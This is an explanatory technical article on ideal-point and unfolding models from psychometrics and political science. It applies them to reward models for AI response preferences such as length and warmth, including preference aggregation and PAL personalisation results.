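The GGUM needs a lot of data. The original report, *The Generalized Graded Unfolding Model* (Roberts, Donoghue and Laughlin, 1998), estimates from simulations that accurate values for the statements require about 750 people, and accurate positions for the people require about 20 statements with six answer categories each. *Enhancing Precision in the Generalized Graded Unfolding Model (GGUM)* (Liu) treats the need for more than 750 people as a practical limitation and tests whether outside judgements of where each statement lies could reduce the number needed.

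A response's position on length can be computed directly from its word count. If δ is the base-2 logarithm of the word count and all responses share α and τ, the developer has to estimate only those two parameters and each user's ideal for a yes-or-no question. Twenty judgements per user may still be hard to get. For warmth or caution, where the developer must also estimate each response's position, the original requirements are a better guide.

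A second drawback is that it can be unclear which side a person is on. In the GGUM, agreement is the same at equal distances above and below a statement, so a response to a statement at the centre of the scale shows how extreme a person is but not in which direction. This is probably why 61% of people in the immigration survey had estimated positions with more than one peak. Lei and Rodriguez advise against short questionnaires made up mostly of central statements.

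The same thing can happen with length. In the earlier example, a user who rejects a 200-word response could equally well have an ideal of 25 words or of 1,600. Showing the same user an 800-word response would usually reveal which, since someone with an ideal of 1,600 accepts it 78% of the time and someone with an ideal of 25 only 5% of the time. So each user should judge responses of clearly different lengths, preferably including some near the ends of the plausible range.

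The GGUM's symmetry is also a substantive assumption, and it is often doubtful. For the statement about conditional legal status, the GGUM had to estimate equal disagreement at both political extremes. Lei and Rodriguez's model has separate parameters for the two sides, and its estimates showed much milder disagreement among the most extreme Democrats than among the most extreme Republicans. Moving from the dominance model to the GGUM improved the fit score by 3,817 points, about nine times the 420 points gained on this survey by allowing asymmetry. A developer who thinks users mind missing information more than extra words could start with a symmetric curve on a scale of doublings, which already treats 100 words too few as worse than 100 too many. The developer could then check whether the errors still differ between the two sides.

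The GGUM also requires disagreement to be strongest at both extremes, so it can't represent a statement that people there agree with, such as "this response is the wrong length". Lei and Rodriguez warn that fitting it to a reversed statement like this gives a flat curve, which makes the statement look uninformative. Reversing the answers before fitting solves the problem, provided someone notices it.

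The critics' main practical objection, that good middle statements are scarce, hardly affects length. A sentence that expresses moderate orderliness is hard to write, but anyone can produce a 200-word response. Middle levels of caution are harder to produce. A response that answers a medical question but adds a warning contains two things to object to, like the immigration statement that combines legal status with a fine. Someone who rejects it may dislike the warning or the advice for reasons that have little to do with how cautious the response is overall.

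## Ideal-point estimation from political science

Political scientists have long used recorded votes, or roll calls, to estimate legislators' positions. Their standard model assumes that each legislator's preference over policies has a single peak, but it implies that the chance of voting for a given bill only rises, or only falls, with the legislator's position. Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004) derive this in *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*, and the same algebra applies to a person choosing between two responses.

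A legislator with ideal point θ compares the policy that a yea vote supports, at position ζ, with the policy that a nay vote supports (usually current law), at ψ. The utility of each policy is minus its squared distance from the ideal, plus a random term:

$$U_{\text{yea}}=-(\theta-\zeta)^2+\varepsilon_{\text{yea}},\qquad U_{\text{nay}}=-(\theta-\psi)^2+\varepsilon_{\text{nay}}.$$

The legislator votes for the policy with the higher utility. Leaving out the random terms, yea leads by

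$$(\theta-\psi)^2-(\theta-\zeta)^2=2\theta(\zeta-\psi)+\psi^2-\zeta^2.$$

Both squares contain θ², which cancels, so the lead is a straight line in θ. If the difference between the random terms is normal with mean zero and standard deviation *s*, the probability of a yea vote is

$$P(\text{yea})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{2(\zeta-\psi)}{s}\left(\theta-\frac{\zeta+\psi}{2}\right)\right).$$

This is a dominance model with Φ in place of the logistic function. The midpoint between the bill and the law corresponds to the statement's position, and the distance between them determines the slope. Clinton and colleagues point out that educational testing uses the same model, with a student's ability in place of the ideal point.

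In the earlier example, with current law at 2 and a bill at 6, setting *s* = 8 reduces the formula to Φ(θ − 4). The probability of a yea vote is then 2% for a legislator at 2, 50% at 4, 98% at 6 and almost 100% at 10. The legislator at 10 likes the bill less than the legislator at 6 does (a utility of −16 against 0), but is even more likely to vote yea because they dislike current law so much more (−64 against −16).

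Political scientists call the quadratic-utility voting model an ideal-point model because utility has a peak, while psychometricians would call it a dominance model because the agreement curve has none. The terms differ because the two fields study different tasks. A voter with ideal point θ compares two positions, so θ² cancels and the difference in utility is linear in θ. Someone answering a questionnaire judges a single statement at position δ and agrees if it is close enough, say if (θ − δ)² is below some limit. Nothing cancels in this case, so agreement peaks at θ = δ. The same single-peaked preferences can therefore produce a rising curve in a vote and a peaked one in a questionnaire. As a function of the response, with θ fixed, the reward has a peak in both cases.

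The model describes most voting in the US Congress well. Using a single left–right scale, Clinton and colleagues correctly classified 89.9% of 444,326 individual votes in the House of 1999–2001. Of the 1,073 roll calls, 1,007 helped to distinguish members on that scale.

### A pair of responses as a roll call

To turn a roll call into a comparison of two responses, put the response lengths *x<sub>i</sub>* and *x<sub>j</sub>* in place of ζ and ψ, and the user's ideal length *u* in place of θ. With logistic noise instead of normal noise, the log-odds of choosing *i* are

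$$2\gamma u\,(x_i-x_j)-\gamma\,(x_i^2-x_j^2),$$

which is the quadratic reward under the Bradley-Terry model. The pair midpoint does the job of the midpoint between bill and law. A user with an ideal of 300 words who compares responses of 100 and 400 words is in the same position as a legislator who compares current law with a bill.

Unlike the number of words in a response, a bill's position can't be measured directly, so Clinton and colleagues have to estimate the ideal points and the bills together. If they knew either the ideal points or each bill's slope and midpoint, they could estimate the other by regression. Their algorithm starts from arbitrary values and alternates between the two steps thousands of times, drawing random values that fit the votes. For 100 senators and 534 roll calls, it estimates 1,168 numbers, one per senator and two per roll call. If the positions of the bills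 and current law were known, it would need to estimate only 101 numbers (the ideal points and one noise level).

Using word counts as known positions, rather than estimating positions from choices, is especially important for preference data because often only one person or a few people judge a given pair, whereas up to 100 senators vote on each bill. Suppose 1,000 people judge 20 pairs each and no pair appears twice. Treating the pairs as bills with unknown positions would mean estimating 41,000 numbers from 20,000 choices. Using word counts as the positions reduces the 41,000 to 1,001.

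The quadratic reward is a weighted sum of *x* and *x*², so an ordinary logistic regression without an intercept can fit it. Its two predictors are the differences in *x* and in *x*² between the responses in each pair. In the running example, with length measured in doublings, their weights are 2 and −0.5.

| Pair (words) | Difference in *x* | Difference in *x*² | Log-odds for the longer: 2 × (difference in *x*) − 0.5 × (difference in *x*²) |
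|---|---|---|---|
| 50 against 100 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 100 against 200 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 200 against 400 | 1 | 5 | −0.5 |
| 400 against 800 | 1 | 7 | −1.5 |
| 200 against 800 | 2 | 12 | −2.0 |

A linear reward with a squared feature therefore includes both the straight-line and ideal-point models, so the developer doesn't have to choose between them before fitting. A positive weight on *x*² would give a worst level instead of a best one. With several attributes, the regression needs a linear and a squared column for each. If the best length depends on how warm the response is, it also needs the product of length and warmth.

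The ideal point *u* appears only in the weight on *x*, which is 2γ*u*. Suppose *x* is length in hundreds of words, and two users care equally strongly about length but have ideals of 100 and 400 words. If γ is 0.5, their weights on *x* are 1 and 4, and both have a weight of −0.5 on *x*².

### When both extremes oppose the middle

A monotone agreement curve can't describe a vote in which the far left and the far right vote nay and the middle votes yea. Suppose current law is at 7 and a bill is at 5, so the bill moves policy to the left. Under the standard model, a member at 0 is almost certain to vote yea. If that member votes nay because the bill doesn't go far enough, the vote must be either a very unlikely error or a sign that the member belongs to the right of 6, the midpoint between the bill and current law. After enough such votes, moving the member to the right fits the data better.

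*Ends Against the Middle*, by Duck-Mayr and Montgomery, starts with an example from the House of 2019–2021. DW-NOMINATE, the most widely used set of ideology scores for Congress, placed Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat well known for being on the left, to the right of about 90% of House Democrats and just left of the median of the whole House. The other members of the Squad, Ilhan Omar, Ayanna Pressley and Rashida Tlaib, also scored on the conservative side of their party. All four had regularly voted with the Republicans against their own party.

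Their stated reasons were usually the opposite of the Republicans' reasons. The *Online Appendix* (2021) to the same study gives the example of a $738 billion defence bill. Republicans wanted to spend more (President Trump had asked for $750 billion), while Omar objected to spending that much. This is like some people rejecting a response as too short and others rejecting it as too long, when the record shows only "nay".

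Duck-Mayr and Montgomery fitted the GGUM to 846 roll calls by 438 members and compared it with the model of Clinton and colleagues. The GGUM ranked the Squad as the most liberal members of the House. The log-likelihood, which is higher for a better fit, rose from −37,308 with the Clinton model to −34,595 with the GGUM. The GGUM needs one more parameter per roll call, but the gain of 2,713 is large relative to the 846 parameters added.

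Across all votes, though, the gain is tiny. The typical probability that the model gave to the vote a member actually cast rose from about 0.90 to 0.91, and both models classified 96% of votes correctly. One would expect this if the monotone model fails badly for a few people and works for nearly everyone else. An earlier draft of *Ends Against the Middle*, which covers only the votes up to June 2019, reports separate figures for the Squad and compares the GGUM with NOMINATE, the family of models behind DW-NOMINATE. On final-passage votes, the GGUM classified 95.5% of the Squad's votes correctly, compared with 88.8% for one-dimensional NOMINATE, which was no better than chance at telling their nays from their yeas. A developer who looks only at average accuracy could miss a similar failure for users with unusual tastes.

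Duck-Mayr and Montgomery estimate that 17% of roll calls in that House were of this kind, with a curve that turned within the range of members' positions. Across both chambers from 2007 to 2021, the share ranged from about one in ten to one in three. The evidence is weaker for the Supreme Court, where the same pattern appears when liberal and conservative justices both dissent. The GGUM fitted the data better than the monotone models, but it predicted held-out votes no better than the standard monotone model for the Court (81% correct for both).

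The votes might instead reflect a second dimension, such as loyalty to party leaders, on which both extremes agree. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery simulated votes from a two-dimensional monotone model, and the GGUM recovered the main dimension with a correlation above 0.99 and did not misplace moderates at the extremes. When they fitted a two-dimensional monotone model to the real votes, it still placed the Squad among the moderates. But they concede that a second dimension could distort the GGUM's estimates if it were related to extremity, for instance if loyalty declined towards both ends. The members' public statements are probably the best evidence against this for the votes in the study. The same doubt applies to length. People who reject 900-word responses may be objecting to repetition, in which case an apparent peak in length would reflect another attribute.

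It is less clear why a member at 0 would vote nay, since the bill is closer to 0 than current law is. Some scholars think such members want to show voters how principled they are, and others think they are holding out for a better bill. In both explanations, members consider more than which of the two options is closer.

People who must pick one of two responses can't reject both, but many interfaces let them say that both are bad or ask for another response. Suppose the responses have 150 and 250 words. Someone who wants 25 words and someone who wants 1,600 may both say "both bad". The developer should record this answer separately from a tie and model it with a peaked curve. Under the quadratic reward, an even choice between responses of different lengths means that the ideal is at the pair's midpoint, while "both bad" suggests that the ideal is far from both responses.

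### A model with two nay positions

The GGUM is not derived from a theory of voting. In *A Novel Class of Unfolding Models for Binary Preference Data*, Lei and Rodriguez (2023) derive a peaked curve from the voting model itself by giving each roll call three positions instead of two, with the yea position between two nay positions. One nay position is current law, and the other is a more extreme policy that some members would rather hold out for. Each position has a quadratic utility plus a random term, and a member votes yea only if the yea position has the highest total.

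If the random terms are normal, this is the probit unfolding model. The probability of a yea vote is then the chance that two correlated normal variables both stay below their limits, which requires a computer. A version with logistic choice probabilities, which Lei and Rodriguez (2024), in *Logit unfolding choice models for binary data*, develop, is easy to calculate by hand:

$$P(\text{yea})=\frac{e^{-(\theta-\psi_2)^2}}{e^{-(\theta-\psi_1)^2}+e^{-(\theta-\psi_2)^2}+e^{-(\theta-\psi_3)^2}}.$$

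Here ψ₂ is the yea position, and ψ₁ and ψ₃ are the nay positions. Suppose lower values are further left, with current law at 1, the bill at 0 and the more radical alternative at −1.5.

| Member's position | Chance of yea, current law as the only nay position | Chance of yea, two nay positions |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 99% | 2% |
| −1 | 95% | 32% |
| 0 | 73% | 68% |
| 1 | 27% | 27% |
| 2 | 5% | 5% |

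Adding the radical alternative changes almost nothing in the predicted votes of members on the right, but it changes the far left's predicted vote from a certain yea to a near-certain nay. If the alternative is so far away that no member prefers it, the formula becomes the ordinary monotone model. The unfolding model can therefore fit both party-line votes and votes in which both ends oppose the middle.

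The three positions also allow the curve to be asymmetric, unlike the GGUM's, whose symmetry Lei and Rodriguez call somewhat arbitrary. Each side has its own slope and midpoint. In the example, the bill is 1.5 times as far from the radical alternative as from current law, so the left side has 1.5 times the slope.

The model shares the GGUM's trouble with reversed wording. It always places yea in the middle, so it has no curve for a vote to reject a bill that both extremes oppose. Lei and Rodriguez's later model for graded answers removed this weakness by estimating from the data which end of the answer scale belongs in the middle.

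Lei and Rodriguez compared a monotone model, the GGUM and a probit unfolding model on the 18 Houses from 1987 to 2022, using a criterion that penalises complexity. The probit unfolding model beat the monotone model in every House and the GGUM in all but four, where the GGUM's lead was very small. Both unfolding models ranked the Squad among the most liberal Democrats.

The case for the new model over the GGUM is weaker than the case for either over a monotone model. In the House of 2001–2003, where the two unfolding models disagree most, Lei and Rodriguez list seven Democrats whom their model ranks as clearly more centrist than the GGUM does. Six of them belonged to centrist groups in the party, which is encouraging, but Lei and Rodriguez looked up the affiliations after seeing the rankings. Since the 110th Congress (2007–2009), the two models have ranked members almost identically, so a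 developer who already has GGUM software may lose little by using it.

A flexible curve can also overfit. A few odd votes may come from distraction or a favour to a colleague, and a peaked curve could fit them as if they reflected a principle. Lei and Rodriguez give this as a reason to use the logistic version, whose random terms have heavier tails and so better allow for occasional votes far from what the model predicts.

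### Quadratic or Gaussian: liking far from the ideal

So far, utility has fallen with the square of distance. NOMINATE instead uses a Gaussian utility, which has the shape of a bell curve. As a reward for length, it would be

$$r(x)=A\,e^{-\frac12 w^2(x-u)^2},$$

where *A* is the height of the peak and *w* sets how narrow it is. Near the ideal, this is almost the same as a quadratic reward with γ = *Aw*²/2. Further away it flattens out, while the quadratic keeps getting steeper.

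*The Structure of Utility in Spatial Models of Voting* (Carroll, Lewis and colleagues, 2012) illustrates the difference between quadratic and Gaussian utility with a legislator who wants no new fighter jets and must choose between buying 1,000 and 998. With quadratic utility, the gap in utility between the options is 1,000² − 998² = 3,996, about 17 times the gap between 60 jets and 58. With Gaussian utility, the legislator is nearly indifferent because both numbers are so far from zero.

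The next table applies both rewards to pairs of responses when the ideal length is 200 words. The quadratic still has γ = 0.5, and the Gaussian has *A* = 4 and *w* = 0.5, which makes the two agree near the peak.

| Pair (words) | Longer wins, quadratic | Longer wins, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 200 against 400 | 38% | 38% |
| 400 against 800 | 18% | 25% |
| 800 against 1,600 | 8% | 24% |
| 1,600 against 3,200 | 3% | 32% |
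| 6,400 against 12,800 | 0.4% | 47% |

As both responses move farther from a person's ideal point, the person becomes more likely to choose the closer one under the quadratic reward, while under the Gaussian reward the probability of choosing either approaches one half.

To find out which shape fits real votes, Carroll and colleagues wrote the Gaussian as a sum whose first term is the quadratic. They multiplied the later terms by a weight between 0 and 1, which they estimated from the votes. A weight of 0 gives the quadratic and a weight of 1 gives the Gaussian. The method worked on simulated votes, estimating 0.05 for quadratic data and 0.99 for Gaussian data. For the US Senate of 2005–2007, the estimate was 0.996, even though they had started the estimation at 0 to favour the quadratic. In the House, the data strongly favoured the Gaussian in every Congress after the 1820s. In the Senate,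 which has fewer members, the data did so consistently only from the late 1940s. The weights were at least 0.98 for the Supreme Court, the European Parliament, the French Fourth Republic and the California legislature.

This result is remarkably consistent, and it fits with psychological experiments on how people judge the similarity of lights and sounds, in which large differences also blur together. But there are two reasons for caution. First, Carroll and colleagues had to estimate the positions of the bills along with the shape of the utility, and they acknowledge that the answer depends on what one assumes about the random terms. Second, they compared only two shapes. Votes in which both ends oppose the middle would favour the Gaussian over the quadratic, because a nay from the far left is less surprising if the far left is nearly indifferent between the options. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery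 suspect that NOMINATE accommodates some of these votes in this way. It can't predict them, though, because even with a Gaussian utility a member is always more likely to vote for the closer option, and the probability of a yea crosses 50% only once.

The choice of shape seems to matter little for estimating ideal points. In the Senate data, ideal points from the mixed model had a correlation of 0.950 with those from the quadratic model and 0.958 with those from the Gaussian model. The shape matters a lot for scoring responses that are far too long, and it can also matter when the training data contain such responses. If one person picks a 12,800-word response over a 6,400-word one, the training penalty is 5.5 under the quadratic reward and 0.8 under the Gaussian. A handful of careless choices like this could therefore noticeably flatten a fitted quadratic or shift its peak.

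The Gaussian also has a drawback: ordinary logistic regression can't fit it, because it isn't a weighted sum of *x* and *x*². The developer can fit the quadratic first and switch to the Gaussian only if the quadratic mispredicts preferences between responses that are both far too long. Because the developer knows the lengths, this check is much more direct than any that Carroll and colleagues could make with bills.

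### Direction, origin and unit

Votes depend only on distances, so we can't use them to determine where zero is on the scale, how long one unit is, or which end is left. Adding 3 to every ideal point and policy position, or reversing all their signs, leaves the distances and the predicted votes unchanged. Doubling all these numbers quadruples the squared distances, but quadrupling *s* cancels this out. Statisticians say that such a model is not identified, meaning that different sets of numbers fit any possible data equally well.

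The modeller has to fix the origin, unit and direction of the scale by assumption. Clinton and colleagues suggest putting two well-known senators at fixed positions, for example the liberal Ted Kennedy at −1 and the conservative Jesse Helms at +1. Alternatively, the modeller can set the mean of the ideal points to 0 and their standard deviation to 1. This fixes the origin and the unit but not the direction, so the modeller also has to specify which side one member is on. In *d* dimensions, the number of restrictions is *d*(*d* + 1), because the axes can also rotate. Two dimensions therefore need six restrictions, which the modeller can supply by fixing both coordinates of three legislators.

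Unfolding models make the direction of the scale harder to fix, since a nay vote can come from either side. When Duck-Mayr and Montgomery fitted the GGUM to the Senate of the early 1970s, the estimates for the conservative Barry Goldwater jumped between the ends of the scale. Constraining the signs of a few members' positions during estimation doesn't reliably prevent this, so they ran the algorithm without constraints and afterwards flipped every draw that placed Kennedy on the right. In *pumBayes*, a software package for the probit unfolding model (Shi, Rodriguez and Lei, 2025), the user likewise names a member whose position must be positive.

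Even with a well-chosen scale, votes do not determine every parameter. The voting curve has only a slope and a midpoint, but these depend on three unknowns, the two policy positions and the noise *s*. A bill at 6 with current law at 2 and *s* = 8 gives the same curve as a bill at 5 with current law at 3 and *s* = 4. As Carroll and colleagues note, a quadratic model also cannot distinguish a person who cares strongly about policy from one whose votes contain less noise. It can estimate only the ratio of how strongly a person cares to the noise in their votes.

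Most of the indeterminacy in ideal-point models disappears for response length, because a word count already has a direction, an origin and a unit. An ideal of 200 words means the same thing in every dataset. But the strength of a preference still cannot be separated from noise, because γ is the ratio of the two. If γ is twice as large for one group of users as for another, the first group may care more about length, or its members may have judged more carefully.

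As in political science, a developer who infers levels of an attribute like warmth from people's choices might find warm responses at the positive end in one fit and at the negative end in the next. Setting the mean ideal point to zero doesn't make two fits comparable, because a population that likes warmer responses would also get a mean of zero. A simple remedy is to write one curt and one effusive response to each of several prompts, set their levels at −1 and +1, and include them in every round of data collection. These anchors serve the same purpose as Kennedy and Helms, so an ideal of 0.5 has the same meaning in every round.

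## When the best level depends on the prompt and the person

An ideal point is specific to one person and one prompt, but most reward models learn from many people's judgements on many prompts. The pooled choices may not fit any Bradley-Terry model, even if each person's own choices fit one perfectly. They can also peak at a level that nobody likes best.

### People with evenly spread ideals

Suppose responses vary in warmth from 0 (curt) to 1 (effusive), people's ideals are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and everyone always picks the response nearer to their ideal. Each person's choices then fit a Bradley-Terry model with a very steep quadratic reward. When people compare responses at 0 and 0.25, the midpoint is 0.125, so the 87.5% whose ideals lie above it pick the warmer response. The table gives this share for three pairs.

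| Pair | Midpoint | Warmer response wins | Best Bradley-Terry fit to all three pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 against 0.25 | 0.125 | 87.5% | 80% |
| 0.25 against 0.5 | 0.375 | 62.5% | 55% |
| 0 against 0.5 | 0.25 | 75% | 83% |

The log-odds in the first two rows are 1.95 and 0.51. Under Bradley-Terry they must add, so the response at 0.5 should beat the one at 0 with log-odds 2.46, or 92% of the time. It wins only 75% of the time, because everyone with an ideal below 0.25 picks the curt response. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to all three pairs misses each share by about eight percentage points.

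Replacing the logistic function with another curve would not help, because the pooled choices violate strong stochastic transitivity. This condition says that if most people prefer C to B and most prefer B to A, the majority for C over A must be at least as large as either of those majorities. Here it would have to be at least 87.5%. The condition holds in any model that gives each response a single score and in which a larger lead in score means a higher chance of winning. Chen and colleagues, who developed the PAL reward model, point out that Bradley-Terry and the ideal-point model for a single person are both models of this kind.

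One person's choices can also violate strong stochastic transitivity if their ideal shifts from one occasion to the next. Coombs tested this in 1958 by having people choose repeatedly between shades of grey. The condition mostly held when all three shades were on the same side of a person's ideal grey, and failed much more often when they were on both sides. A small shift in the ideal doesn't change a person's order of preference among shades that are all too dark, but it can easily reverse their preference between a shade that is slightly too dark and one that is slightly too light.

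The violation has a limited effect in this example. The fitted scores still rank 0.5 above 0.25 and 0.25 above 0, as the majorities do, so a developer can use them to predict which response most people prefer for every pair in the table. The scores don't accurately predict how many people prefer it, and they overestimate that share most for the widest pair.

### A divided group

Suppose half the people want 100 words and half want 800, and each person has a quadratic reward with γ = 0.5 per squared doubling. A 283-word response is 1.5 doublings from both ideals. It beats a 100-word response 25% of the time among people who want 100 words and 97% of the time among people who want 800, or about 61% overall. By symmetry, it also beats an 800-word response 61% of the time.

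When this group's data are pooled, the longer response wins 65% of comparisons between 100 and 200 words, 50% between 200 and 400, and 35% between 400 and 800. Nobody's ideal is 283 words, and everyone feels as strongly as in the earlier examples. But the pooled data look quite ordinary, so a developer would probably conclude that people like about 283 words and don't feel very strongly about it.

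Under a quadratic reward, 283 words is nevertheless the best single length for this group. If ū is the mean ideal, the average loss from giving everyone length *x* is

$$\operatorname{mean}\left[\gamma(x-u)^2\right]=\gamma(x-\bar u)^2+\gamma\operatorname{Var}(u).$$

The first term is zero when *x* is the mean ideal, which is 1.5 doublings above 100 words. The second term comes from disagreement between people, and no single length can reduce it. Here it is 0.5 × 1.5² = 1.125. Each person loses that much compared with their ideal response, which they would prefer to the compromise 75% of the time. If everyone got 100 words, half the people would lose nothing and the other half would lose 4.5, an average of 2.25. If 70% of people wanted 100 words and 30% wanted 800, the best compromise would be 187 words.

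Whether a compromise is best depends heavily on the shape of the reward, though. The quadratic penalises large misses severely, so it favours a response that is somewhat wrong for everyone over one that is very wrong for half. If liking falls in proportion to distance, every length from 100 to 800 words has the same average loss. With a Gaussian reward of height 1 and the same curvature as the quadratic near the peak, the compromise is worse than either extreme. It gives everyone a reward of 0.32, while a 100-word response gives half the people 1 and the other half 0.01, for an average of 0.51. The 283-word compromise wins only 46% of comparisons against either extreme. A developer can test whether the compromise is better by having people compare it directly with each extreme.

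Wide pairs can also show that a group is divided. At a midpoint of 200 words, the longer response wins 57% of comparisons between 141 and 283 words and 55% of comparisons between 100 and 400. If everyone shared one ideal and had a quadratic reward, doubling the gap would double the log-odds, so the second figure would be 65%. In a divided group, a wider gap makes the two halves more certain of opposite answers. A reward that flattens far from the ideal could produce a similar pattern, so a better test is to give the same people several comparisons and check whether some of them consistently choose the short responses.

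### What a pooled score rewards

Reward models trained on pooled comparisons settle disagreements by a rule that the developer may not have chosen. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, describe a result by Siththaranjan and colleagues that if a Bradley-Terry model can give every response any score, and people compare every pair equally often, its scores rank the responses by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by how often they win on average against all the others. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, cite this as an example of developers adopting a voting rule even when they mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

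Borda count can rank one response first even when a majority prefers another. Suppose 55% of people have an ideal of 250 words, 45% have an ideal of 450, and everyone prefers the response closer to their ideal, with distance measured in doublings of length. People compare responses of 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 words. The 200-word response beats each of the others with at least 55% of the votes. But the 400-word response wins 86% of its comparisons on average and the 200-word response only 78%, so the 400-word response gets the highest Borda score. The difference comes from the comparisons with the 800-word response, which everyone ranks below the 400-word response but 45% of people rank above the 200-word one. If the developer leaves the 800-word response out of the data, the 200-word response comes first.

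A length of 400 words may not be the wrong choice here, since it is closer to what the minority wants and most of the majority would hardly mind. It is more concerning for a developer that the best length changed even though everyone's preferences stayed the same.

Ge and colleagues prove that when the score is a weighted sum of features, the usual training penalty and a wide class of similar ones can produce a reward that ranks response B above response A even though every person prefers A. Their proof uses features and voters constructed for the purpose, so it doesn't show that this is common or that it happens with length. They also design a rule that always respects unanimous preferences and follows the majority's ranking whenever a weighted sum can represent it.

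### Several rewards instead of one

A developer can avoid the compromise by training several reward models on the pooled data, each with its own peak. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) choose the reward models so that the share of them favouring a response matches the share of people who prefer it. For the divided group, two equally weighted rewards with peaks at 100 and 800 words would come close to this match. The developer then trains one language model on each reward and can show users both responses, let them choose a model, or pick one at random.

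Halpern and colleagues prove that a number of rewards proportional to 1/ε is enough to achieve an average squared error of ε, however many people there are. Their method also doesn't require records of who made which judgement, which many datasets lack.

When a dataset doesn't record who made each judgment, it gives only the share of judgments that favor each option in a pair. Halpern and colleagues note that infinitely many mixtures of individual preferences produce exactly the same shares for every pair, so nobody can recover the true mixture from the shares alone.

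This impossibility is much less of a problem for an attribute with a known scale and a single peak. In the warmth example, the share of people who pick the warmer response is the share whose ideals are above the midpoint between the two responses. The developer can therefore recover the even spread of ideals from the shares of 87.5%, 75% and 62.5% at midpoints of 0.125, 0.25 and 0.375, without any information about individuals. When people choose with some error, the developer needs pairs of responses that are far apart on the scale, so that the noise matters less, and has to assume that liking falls about equally fast on both sides of the peak. The distribution of ideals is enough to judge whether adapting to individuals is worth the trouble, but it doesn't identify which user wants what.

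### Letting the ideal vary with the prompt

Pooling across prompts causes the same problem as pooling across people. If a factual question calls for 50 words and a cover letter for 800, a reward with one ideal length for both would favour 200 words, which is four times what the question needs and a quarter of what the letter needs. Unlike a person's taste, the prompt is always available to the reward model, so there is little reason not to let the ideal depend on it.

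A simple way to allow for both is to split the ideal into three parts:

$$u_{ic}=a+b_c+v_i,$$

where *a* is the overall level, *b<sub>c</sub>* is the adjustment for prompt *c* and *v<sub>i</sub>* is the adjustment for person *i*. The midpoint identity still holds, with *u<sub>ic</sub>* as the ideal point. The developer can predict *b<sub>c</sub>* from features of the prompt, for example whether it asks a yes-or-no question.

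If length is measured in doublings, the personal part acts as a multiplier. Someone with *v* = −1 wants half as many words as most people, so 25 where others want 50 and 400 where others want 800. One number per person then covers every prompt, and all of that person's judgements help to estimate it. But the assumption that the same multiplier applies to every prompt can easily fail. For example, a programmer may want one-line answers to syntax questions and unusually thorough explanations of a bug.

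### PAL: ideal points in a learned space

Unlike length, most of the qualities people like in a response have no obvious scale, so PAL learns the space in which it measures distance. It starts from the response's embedding, the list of numbers a pretrained language model uses to represent the text. A small neural network *f* maps each embedding to a point in a new space, and training adjusts *f* so that the responses a person prefers tend to lie nearer to that person's ideal point.

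Giving every person a completely separate ideal point in a space with hundreds of dimensions would require far too many judgements. PAL instead learns a few prototype ideal points, **p**₁ to **p**<sub>K</sub>, from everyone's data, and represents each person as a weighted average of them:

$$\mathbf a_i=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{ik}\,\mathbf p_k,\qquad w_{ik}\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}=1.$$

With two prototypes, each person needs only one free number. If length were the only dimension and the prototypes were at 100 and 800 words, a person with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would have an ideal of 187 words.

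For a new person, the developer keeps the network and the prototypes fixed and estimates only the weights. Chen and colleagues prove that, when *f* is linear and enough people have contributed to the shared parts, the number of judgements needed per person grows with the number of prototypes and not with the dimension of the embedding.

PAL has two versions, which handle prompts differently. In the fixed version, PAL-A, the ideal point stays the same for all prompts, and the score is minus the squared distance from it:

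$$r_i(x,c)=-\lVert f(x,c)-f(\mathbf a_i)\rVert^2.$$

The network takes both the prompt *c* and the response *x* as input, so it can still place a 300-word answer to a yes-or-no question far from a 300-word cover letter. HelpSteer's verbosity scale is similarly relative to the prompt.

In the prompt-dependent version, PAL-B, the ideal point itself moves. Each prototype is a function that turns a prompt into an ideal point, and the person's weights average these to give **z**<sub>i</sub>(*c*). The score is an inner product:

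$$r_i(x,c)=\langle f(x),\mathbf z_i(c)\rangle.$$

An inner product looks like a monotone score, since it is a weighted sum of the coordinates of *f*(*x*). But PAL-B normalises *f*(*x*) to length 1, which puts every response on the surface of a sphere. For points on a sphere,

$$\lVert f(x)-\mathbf z_i(c)\rVert^2=1+\lVert \mathbf z_i(c)\rVert^2-2\langle f(x),\mathbf z_i(c)\rangle.$$

The first two terms on the right are the same for every response to a given prompt, so the response nearest to **z**<sub>i</sub>(*c*) has the highest inner product. The score is linear in the coordinates but single-peaked on the sphere. Whether it is also single-peaked in length depends on what the network learns. Suppose responses move along an arc as they get longer. An intermediate length is best if the ideal direction lies partway along the arc, but longer is always better if it lies beyond the end.

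### How well PAL works

The main experiment on text used summaries of Reddit posts. Chen and colleagues took a version of the data in which other researchers had replaced the annotators' real preferences with simulated ones. In the simulated data, a majority of people always prefer the longer summary and a minority always prefer the shorter one. The baselines were ordinary direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, and a personalised form of DPO. The table gives the percentage of choices each model predicted correctly. PAL received ten comparisons from each new person before making predictions.

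| Model | Parameters | People in the training data | New people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 6.7 billion | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| Personalised DPO, five clusters | 6.7 billion | 91.1% | 54.6% |
| PAL, fixed ideal | 352 million | 90.0% | 73.4% |
| PAL, prompt-dependent ideal | 352 million | 92.8% | 91.6% |

PAL's lead of about 37 points over personalised DPO for new people is less impressive than it looks, because personalised DPO treats all new people alike, while PAL had ten of their choices to learn from. The task is also very easy to personalise, since a single comparison between a long summary and a short one shows which group someone belongs to. For people in the training data, where both methods had information about individuals, PAL led by only 1.7 points, though with a much smaller model.

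Every simulated person in this experiment has a monotone preference, which PAL can fit by placing its prototypes beyond the shortest and longest summaries. The experiment therefore shows that PAL can learn differences between people, but it gives no evidence that people have ideal lengths.

The fixed version did much worse on new people, and more data didn't help. Its accuracy was 74.4% with 100 comparisons per person instead of ten. Chen and colleagues recommend the prompt-dependent version as the default and say the fixed one may need extra engineering to work well.

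PAL gained almost nothing from personalisation on real preferences. In an earlier version of the paper, Chen and colleagues trained the fixed version of PAL on the annotators' actual choices between summaries. Its accuracy for people in the training data was 59.3% with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. Another team's personalised language model reached 61.7%.

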